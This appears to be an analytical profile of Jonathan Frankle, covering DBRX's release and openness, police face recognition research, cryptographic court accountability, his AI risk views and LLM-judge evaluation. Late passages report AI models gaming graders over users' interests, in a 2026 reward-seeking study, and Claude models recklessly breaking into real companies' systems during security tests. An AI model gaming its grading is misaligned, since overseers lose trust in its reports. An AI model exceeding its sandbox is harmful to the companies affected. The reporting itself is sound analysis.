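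Frankle doesn't answer this in his argument for access. Anyone free to customise a model is also free to remove its safeguards, and the cheap fine-tuning methods his team has studied can be used for both. The benefits he describes could still outweigh the harm for a model of modest ability. The disagreement is about how capable a model must be before that stops being true, and he proposed no threshold.

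Companies treat release as a choice between publishing a model to the world and keeping it secret. Frankle wondered whether researchers could instead apply for limited access, so that academics could examine a model and learn more about how it was made without everyone being able to download it. Seger and colleagues also favour controlled access for researchers. This compromise would do little for businesses that want to customise a model, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Frankle said he did not have the answer but planned to experiment at Databricks.

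### DBRX

On 27 March 2024, Databricks released DBRX, a language model built by the team that had made MPT. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with blocks of weights, called experts, only some of which are used for each token. DBRX picks 4 of its 16 experts, which allows 1,820 combinations. Two rival open models, Mixtral and Grok-1, pick 2 of 8, which allows 28. Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* reports that having 65 times as many combinations improved quality.

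The design reduces the computation needed to run a large model. DBRX has 132 billion parameters, but only 36 billion are active on any input. All 132 billion still have to fit in memory. At two bytes each they take up 264 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte H100s can hold, so access to DBRX was of little use to Frankle's hobbyist in a basement.

Databricks trained the model on 12 trillion tokens using 3,072 H100s. Training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which is more than 60 times as much as MPT-7B. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that would be 1.8 million chip-hours, or 25 days on the whole cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $3.6 million.

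In 2024 Databricks put the cost of DBRX at $10 million. Two years later, in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi*, its chief executive corrected this, saying the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster. Only $4 million of that went on the run that produced DBRX, and the rest went on downtime and an inexperienced team's mistakes. Releasing the weights gave other developers the result of that run, but Databricks would also have had to explain the mistakes to help them avoid repeating them. This is a practical argument for transparency that Frankle did not make at the FTC.

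Databricks presented DBRX as the best established open model, and as better than GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model.

| Test (% correct) | DBRX Instruct | Mixtral Instruct | Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.7 | 71.4 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.1 | 54.8 | 32.2 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.9 | 61.1 | 26.7 | 57.1 | 92.0 |

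The scores broadly support this, although Databricks chose the tests and took the scores for OpenAI's models from OpenAI. Databricks' claim that DBRX beat every open chat model on standard tests was slightly too strong, since Mixtral did better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (70.1 against 68.9). The mathematics scores depend heavily on the marking software. A newer version that read answers more accurately raised DBRX's score to 72.8 and Llama 2's from 26.7 to 48.4, though neither model had changed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who reviewed the release in Interconnects' *DBRX*, agreed that DBRX was the best open model in absolute performance but thought Mixtral was probably more efficient.

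### How open was it?

DBRX does fairly well by Frankle's standard for access. People could download the weights, modify them and use them commercially, but they first had to accept a licence and share their contact details. Databricks also approved requests for the base model by hand. This was a mild form of the gate Frankle had described, though Databricks did not restrict access to researchers.

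The DBRX licence weakened some of the advantages Frankle had praised in open models. Databricks (2024) forbids anyone to use DBRX or its output to improve another language model, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need special permission. Frankle had said that nobody mediates access to an open model and that it doesn't change underneath its users. But Databricks reserved the right to restrict use that it believed broke the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and required users to make reasonable efforts to adopt the latest version. Such terms are hard to enforce on a copy running on someone else's machines, but a company's lawyers would have to take them seriously. Lambert found the restrictions surprising, and wrote that the people he knew on the Mosaic team did not want the ban on training with outputs.

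DBRX does much worse on transparency, and by the definitions Frankle gave the FTC, it belongs with Llama 2. Databricks described the architecture in detail and reported experiments on the value of its new data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of that data scored 32.1% on the company's own set of tests, slightly above the 30.9% that MPT-7B reached with twice as many tokens. But Databricks did not say where the data came from. The model card, Databricks' *DBRX Base*, describes it as text and code, mostly in English, running up to December 2023, and mentions that the company trained DBRX with proprietary versions of its open-source software. In danielpark's *Train datasets?*, a question on the model's discussion page, a developer trying to compress DBRX asked for even one of the open datasets behind it, but no answer appears there.

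This was a change in practice. Frankle had told the panel that his company historically shared all the details of how it built its models and what it trained them on. That was roughly true of MPT. MosaicML published a table of MPT's data sources, although a precise specification is hard to find, according to the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models.

A group of authors filed a copyright suit on 8 March 2024, 19 days before the release of DBRX, according to Law360's *In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, a statement by the authors' lawyers, cites the published table as an admission that MosaicML had copied their books, because the table listed a collection that included them. Databricks's silence about most of DBRX's data fits Frankle's explanation in January that companies keep quiet about data to reduce their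 legal risk, but nothing public shows that the suit was the reason.

The authors later added DBRX to the suit. They allege that Databricks copied their books while developing the model, but do not allege that the final training data included them. Databricks argued that such copying could not make DBRX itself infringing. In April 2026 Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim proceed (*Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026). He did not decide whether Databricks had infringed anything, and wrote that it might still win on this point. The case had reached the summary judgment stage by mid-2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

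### Open models after DBRX

Databricks promised "much more to come" after DBRX, but there is no sign that it has released another general-purpose open-weight model. Microsoft lists three Databricks models in its catalogue, two of which are versions of DBRX. In 2026 Databricks turned to narrow models for its own products. *Custom Models at Scale* describes three, built in weeks with reinforcement learning. One parses documents, one answers questions from a company's files, and one works in Genie, Databricks' tool for asking questions about business data.

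DBRX had already fallen out of use. The model card showed four downloads of the base version in one month in early 2025, though that count excludes the chat version and copies hosted elsewhere. Lambert had suggested that a company might give a model away to attract customers. Frankle told MIT EECS that DBRX mattered because it showed what customers could build with Databricks' tools. Once better free models appeared, DBRX was a poor advertisement, and Databricks had little reason to pay for a successor.

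Other companies kept releasing models. Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said it had cost far less to develop. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Ghodsi said in CEOInterviews' *Ali Ghodsi on AI model costs* that Chinese open models were "absolutely dominating" where customers were free to choose them, because they were so much cheaper. Large companies had been slower to switch. McLaughlin (2025) found in *Secret Snowflake AI Revenue Figure Shows Brand-Name LLMs Reign Supreme* that they were still drawn to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

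Frankle's doubt about sustainability was therefore right about his own employer but not about open models in general. A company can keep using any model it has downloaded, but if it wants next year's best open model, it is relying largely on Chinese developers to keep giving models away. Palazzolo had told the FTC panel that she found it hard to imagine open developers competing with the most advanced models, given how much money OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had. Open developers still trail, but by less than her remark suggested.

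Databricks now sells access to closed models too. Under a partnership reported by CIO and Leader, its customers can use OpenAI's models directly on their own data. When Frankle spoke to Hiner in 2026, he wanted customers to have a choice of open, closed and custom models, and his argument for openness was now about data rather than weights. He said Databricks stores customers' data in open formats, so they can leave with it and the company has to win their business every day. If it locked them in, he said, it would "atrophy". Databricks has also released Omnigent, open-source software that, according to Latent Space, lets customers combine and control agents from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

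This position suits Databricks, which can make money whichever model a customer picks. Databricks also paid for Hiner's travel to the event where the interview took place. The argument is still reasonable, since a supplier whose customers can leave easily has to treat them well. But being able to leave protects customers from Databricks, not from the companies that make the models. A customer who builds a product on a closed model through Databricks can switch to another model but can't stop the developer from changing or retiring the first, which is the risk Frankle warned about in 2024.

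## Surveillance, regulation and the risks he takes seriously

Frankle's time at Georgetown Law still influences which AI risks worry him most. He was the first staff technologist at its Center on Privacy and Technology, where he studied police use of face recognition and helped develop a course called Computer Programming for Lawyers.

### Police face recognition

A face recognition system compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns the most likely matches. For *The Perpetual Line-Up*, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016) spent a year investigating how many Americans were in police databases and what rules the police followed. They sent more than 100 records requests to police departments and combined the replies with FBI data. They found that police could search the faces of over 117 million adults, about half the adult population. At least 26 states allowed searches of driver's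 licence photographs, so the databases included people who had never been in trouble with the law.

In Pinellas County, Florida, the sheriff's face recognition system ran 8,000 searches a month on the faces of seven million drivers, and officers did not need even reasonable suspicion to run one. No state had a comprehensive law on face recognition. Garvie and colleagues identified 52 agencies that had used it and found few safeguards among them.

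| Safeguard | Agencies (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Reported logging searches and auditing them for misuse | 9 |
| Published a policy on use | 4 |
| Made accuracy tests or thresholds a condition of purchase | 2 |
| Supplied documents showing that its audits worked | 1 |
| Expressly banned tracking people for political, religious or other protected speech | 1 |
| Obtained a legislature's approval for its policy | 1 |

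These counts depend on what agencies chose to disclose. New York's police refused the records request. The Los Angeles police said they had no relevant records, although they had repeatedly announced new face recognition projects.

Black Americans were likely to suffer most from face recognition mistakes. A study co-written by the FBI suggested that the systems were less accurate on their faces, and high arrest rates put more of them in databases of police photographs. Departments relied on officers to reject false matches, but another study found that people without special training got these decisions wrong half the time.

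Garvie and colleagues wanted to let the police keep using face recognition, which had helped catch violent criminals, but with stricter rules for more intrusive searches. Under their proposals, police would need reasonable suspicion for any search and, in most cases, a court order to search licence photographs. They could scan live video only in life-threatening emergencies. Nobody could use face recognition to track people because of their politics, religion or race.

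Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a web page about the investigation, says the investigation prompted a congressional hearing and describes a Maryland bill to regulate face recognition. Face recognition databases still kept growing. New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* later reported that they potentially included more than 133 million people and that at least 31 states let police search licence photographs.

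Alvaro Bedoya, Frankle's co-author, later became an FTC commissioner and spoke after Frankle's panel at the agency's summit in January 2024. He described the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another, they called the police on a Black customer after an alert for someone later described as a white woman with blonde hair. Bedoya and Frankle had warned about these kinds of errors, though Rite Aid is a retailer rather than a police force.

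In an interview with Teixeira (2024) for The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, Frankle explained his idea of privacy using a theory called contextual integrity. Under this theory, a privacy violation occurs when someone collects data in one context and uses it in another, especially one nobody could have foreseen. For example, a licence photograph might end up in a criminal investigation. Frankle argued that most of Databricks' customers meet this standard. A bank that already looks for fraud in its customers' transactions, for instance, might use a language model to explain an alert to its staff.

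### Checks on secret surveillance

Some surveillance has to be secret, at least for a time, because suspects who learn about it will change their behaviour. American judges can order technology companies to hand over a user's data, seal the order, and forbid the company to tell the user. Judges often forget to unseal these orders, so the public may never learn of them. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) showed how cryptography could let the public check the process without seeing the orders.

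- **Commitments.** When a judge issues an order, the court posts a coded version of it to a public record that nobody can erase. The code hides the contents but fixes them, like a sealed envelope, so nobody can alter the order later without detection. The court can also post the date when the seal expires.
- **Zero-knowledge arguments.** An agency can prove that its request to a company matches the judge's order without revealing either document.
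- **Multiparty computation.** Courts can jointly calculate statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing their own figures. In a simple version, each court splits its number into random pieces that add up to the number, and sends each piece to a different computer. No computer can work out a court's number from one piece, but together they can work out the total.

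Frankle and colleagues tested the methods and found them fast enough for use by the roughly 900 federal judges. But cryptography can't force anyone to record what happened. They cited a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest. Their system would make such a forgery easier to detect if the company receiving the order checked the public record, but not if it was helping the prosecutor.

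Frankle later spent years removing waste from computing, but in 2018 he and Ohm argued in *Desirable Inefficiency* that some waste is useful. They describe a stock exchange that sends every trade through 38 miles of coiled cable, adding a 350-microsecond delay meant to stop the fastest traders from exploiting everyone else. An iPhone similarly makes its user wait after a wrong passcode. At ten guesses a second, someone could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 17 minutes, but with an hour's wait after each guess it would take more than a year.

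Ohm and Frankle think regulators should study such designs and require them where they protect values like fairness and trust. Someone would still have to decide what is fair. High-frequency traders, for example, say the exchange with the cable is unfair.

### Informing policy without deciding it

Frankle told Teixeira that people with technical training find it hard to accept that a policy question may have no right answer. He sees his job as going as deep as he can into the technical details and then telling policymakers what they need to know. What they should do with that information depends on their goals, which ideally are to serve society.

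He still wants policy to start from measurement. He has worked on AI policy with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose AI Principles influence governments around the world, and he likes that its economists insist on data. But he gave an example in which data did not settle what a government should do. In surveys people say they value privacy, yet when researchers offered students pizza for their friends' email addresses, many accepted. Perhaps they did not really care about privacy, or perhaps the world makes it hard for people to act on their preferences. A government might leave things alone in the first case and intervene in the second.

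In the OECD discussions, a European official wanted to study AI, fake news and democracy. As a technologist, Frankle at first wondered why democracy was on the list, but then realised that some EU countries had lived without it quite recently. He has compared the American approach of regulating each industry separately with the EU's more general rules, but did not tell Teixeira which he prefers.

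He encourages people to start with local government. City councils often decide whether the police may use face recognition, and someone who turns up to speak may be the only person who does. The 2016 investigation likewise urged police to seek councils' approval for their policies. But a council can't control an FBI database, so Garvie and colleagues also wrote a model law for Congress and the states.

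Frankle's most specific proposal for AI safety, which he made to the FTC panel, was a publicly funded, shared dataset that a student or a start-up could use to fine-tune a model to behave better. This would make safety work cheaper for companies in a hurry, though he did not promise that it would fix any particular problem. The dataset could set only a minimum standard, because a medical chatbot and a coding assistant need to avoid different mistakes.

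### Doubts about AGI and extreme risk

Frankle told the same panel that his friends knew him as a sceptic about claims of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He called AI a medium for making useful machines, much like computer code. In August 2024 he gave Teixeira a fuller account of his views on what models could do, how technology advances, and which dangers deserve attention.

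Frankle said that over the previous 18 months language models had become faster and cheaper, "but they haven't really gotten better". Test scores from the time only partly support this. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's scores rose only from 86.4% to 88.7% on MMLU's exam questions, but from 67.0% to 90.2% on HumanEval's programming problems.

The claim soon became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. By 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as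 resolved within six months.

Frankle has noticed the change in his own work. In 2026 he told Hiner that Databricks' data tool, Genie, had really started to work only in the past few months. Earlier AI found a document and copied out the answer, but Genie now wrote its own queries and combined the results, which he called "nothing short of extraordinary".

His claim about forecasting has held up better. He told Teixeira that technology advances in big bursts, each followed by a long period of consolidation, rather than smoothly along scaling laws. The gains from o1 came largely from a new way of training, which fits that pattern. Resolving 32 of those famous mathematics problems in six months also looks like a burst, since the earlier record was four in a whole year. However, there has been little sign of a long consolidation since 2024. The theory is also no reason to relax, because if progress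 comes in bursts, we can infer very little about the next 18 months from 18 quiet ones.

Even if AI had stopped at GPT-4, he said, policymakers would have plenty to do, because people would spend decades finding new uses for it, some of them frightening. He compared this to the internet, where people kept building new things even though its basic design had barely changed since the 1990s.

Frankle worried less about the possibility that AI might explain how to make a novel bioweapon than about "the more mundane, boring stuff". His example was someone fine-tuning a model to help the police track people by their faces or other biometric data. He did not explain why he thought the biological risk was smaller.

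The leading laboratories have since treated that risk as serious. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous in this way, but both knew their models well and thought the possibility justified the added safeguards.

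Frankle's case against biometric tracking rests on harm that has already happened, so none of this weakens it. His ranking of the risks is weak, however, because putting a common harm ahead of a rare but extreme one requires some estimate of how likely and how bad each is. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people means an average of a thousand deaths a year. Governments can also deal with both problems at once, since a law on police searches does not interfere with safeguards against bioweapons.

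When Teixeira asked about people who expect AI to take over the world, Frankle replied that long-term predictions depend on fraught assumptions about how the technology will evolve. That is a fair objection to predictions with a date, such as Paul Christiano's. Forbes Australia reported that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

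But Frankle's answer does not address Christiano's reason, which is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. There is some evidence for this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader wanted. This is far from a takeover, but the problem could get worse as models become more capable.

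### Measuring whether AI works

Frankle's main concern by then was also about grading, though for more practical reasons. In *Measure AI Quality*, a Databricks talk given shortly before 2026, he argued that AI adoption is held back because companies can't tell whether their systems do what they want, not because the models lack raw intelligence. *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines* describes a similar view, that the best models can do more than people are able to specify and evaluate. This would remain a problem however intelligent the models became. His view had changed considerably since 2024, when he thought the models had stopped improving.

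Frankle said developers routinely write a thousand-word prompt, decide that the answers feel right and release it, though no sensible programmer would write a thousand lines of code, try a few inputs and send the program to 10,000 people. When he asked one customer how it would know whether to upgrade from one version of Claude to the next, it replied that its "vibes guy" was on holiday and would check when he got back.

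Standard benchmarks do not show whether a model suits a particular application, because every application has its own requirements. Frankle compared the search for a universal AI test to buying software tests written without knowledge of what your program should do. Switching to a better model can even make a product worse if the developer tuned the prompt for the old one. He told Hiner that the true measure of success is whether the customer succeeded. Benchmarks can also mislead for simpler reasons. A change in the marking software, for example, raised DBRX's mathematics score by almost six points.

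Frankle would start by listing what an AI application must do and must never do, and then watch how people use it. Shoppers, for instance, asked Amazon's product-review chatbot to do mathematics. For fairly simple applications, he recommends building an AI judge that scores answers as human experts would.

1. Collect realistic inputs. Ten good ones are a start, and 100 to 200 are better.
2. Write a scoring guide. A medical chatbot's answers might need to be accurate, reflect the user's own test results, and stop short of medical advice.
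3. Have at least three experts score the answers separately, discuss their disagreements, and revise the guide until their scores are consistent.
4. Give a language model the same guide, and adjust its prompt until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

The third step often reveals that people who built a system together disagree about what it should do. To measure agreement, Frankle's team uses statistics developed by Klaus Krippendorff, the best known of which is

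α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected),

where D(observed) is how much the raters disagree and D(expected) is how much they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0. The correction matters when failures are rare. Two people who each approve 95% of answers at random will agree 90.5% of the time, but their α will be about 0.

The judge then needs testing on examples that weren't used to adjust its prompt, or its agreement with the experts may look better than it is. A small test set can also miss rare failures. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and with 10,000 users, that failure rate could mean 300 bad answers. Frankle's method is therefore better at finding common mistakes than at ruling out the rare, severe ones that worry people like Christiano. Training a model further to satisfy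 the judge would also reward the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

He is modest about the method. He compared it to moving software engineering from 1961 to 1962, and said agents that take thousands of steps need something more sophisticated. SiliconANGLE's *How Databricks' Agent Bricks uses AI to judge AI* (2025) describes a Databricks product that creates such judges automatically, so Databricks has a commercial interest in the subject, but a company could follow the four steps without buying anything from it. His wider claim, that measurement matters more than intelligence, rests mostly on his experience with customers. Genie's recent improvement may count against that claim if better models caused it, but he did not say what the cause was.

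### Agents with a person's permissions

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for instance by searching files, running programs or sending messages. Frankle told Hiner that giving an agent the same permissions as the employee using it does not make it safe, because it can do things the employee would never have the time or creativity to do. An employee may be allowed to open thousands of colleagues' calendars and expense claims but would never compare them all. An agent trying to predict staffing needs could compare them in minutes and work out who was ill or looking for another job.

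Permissions designed for people rely partly on people being slow. Officials could always look up one driver's photograph, but face recognition software let them search millions. An AI agent also removes the protection that slowness gave. A limit on how many records an agent may open in an hour would restore some of it and be a good example of desirable inefficiency.

Frankle said that agents cause trouble "not with bad intentions, just because things happen". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a serious case. During security tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions. But it judged that they had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems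 were real. Such incidents make it harder to separate the mundane risks Frankle worries about from the extreme risks he doubts.

Frankle called the governance of agents "one of the key problems of our time" and admitted he had no complete answer. Databricks sells software that tracks and controls how a company's staff and agents use AI models. In his discussion with Hiner, Frankle treated the problem as one for engineers and mentioned neither the EU AI Act nor the American measures of 2026. In 2018 he and Ohm wanted regulators to require protective designs when companies did not adopt them voluntarily. He has not said whether he would want the same for agents.
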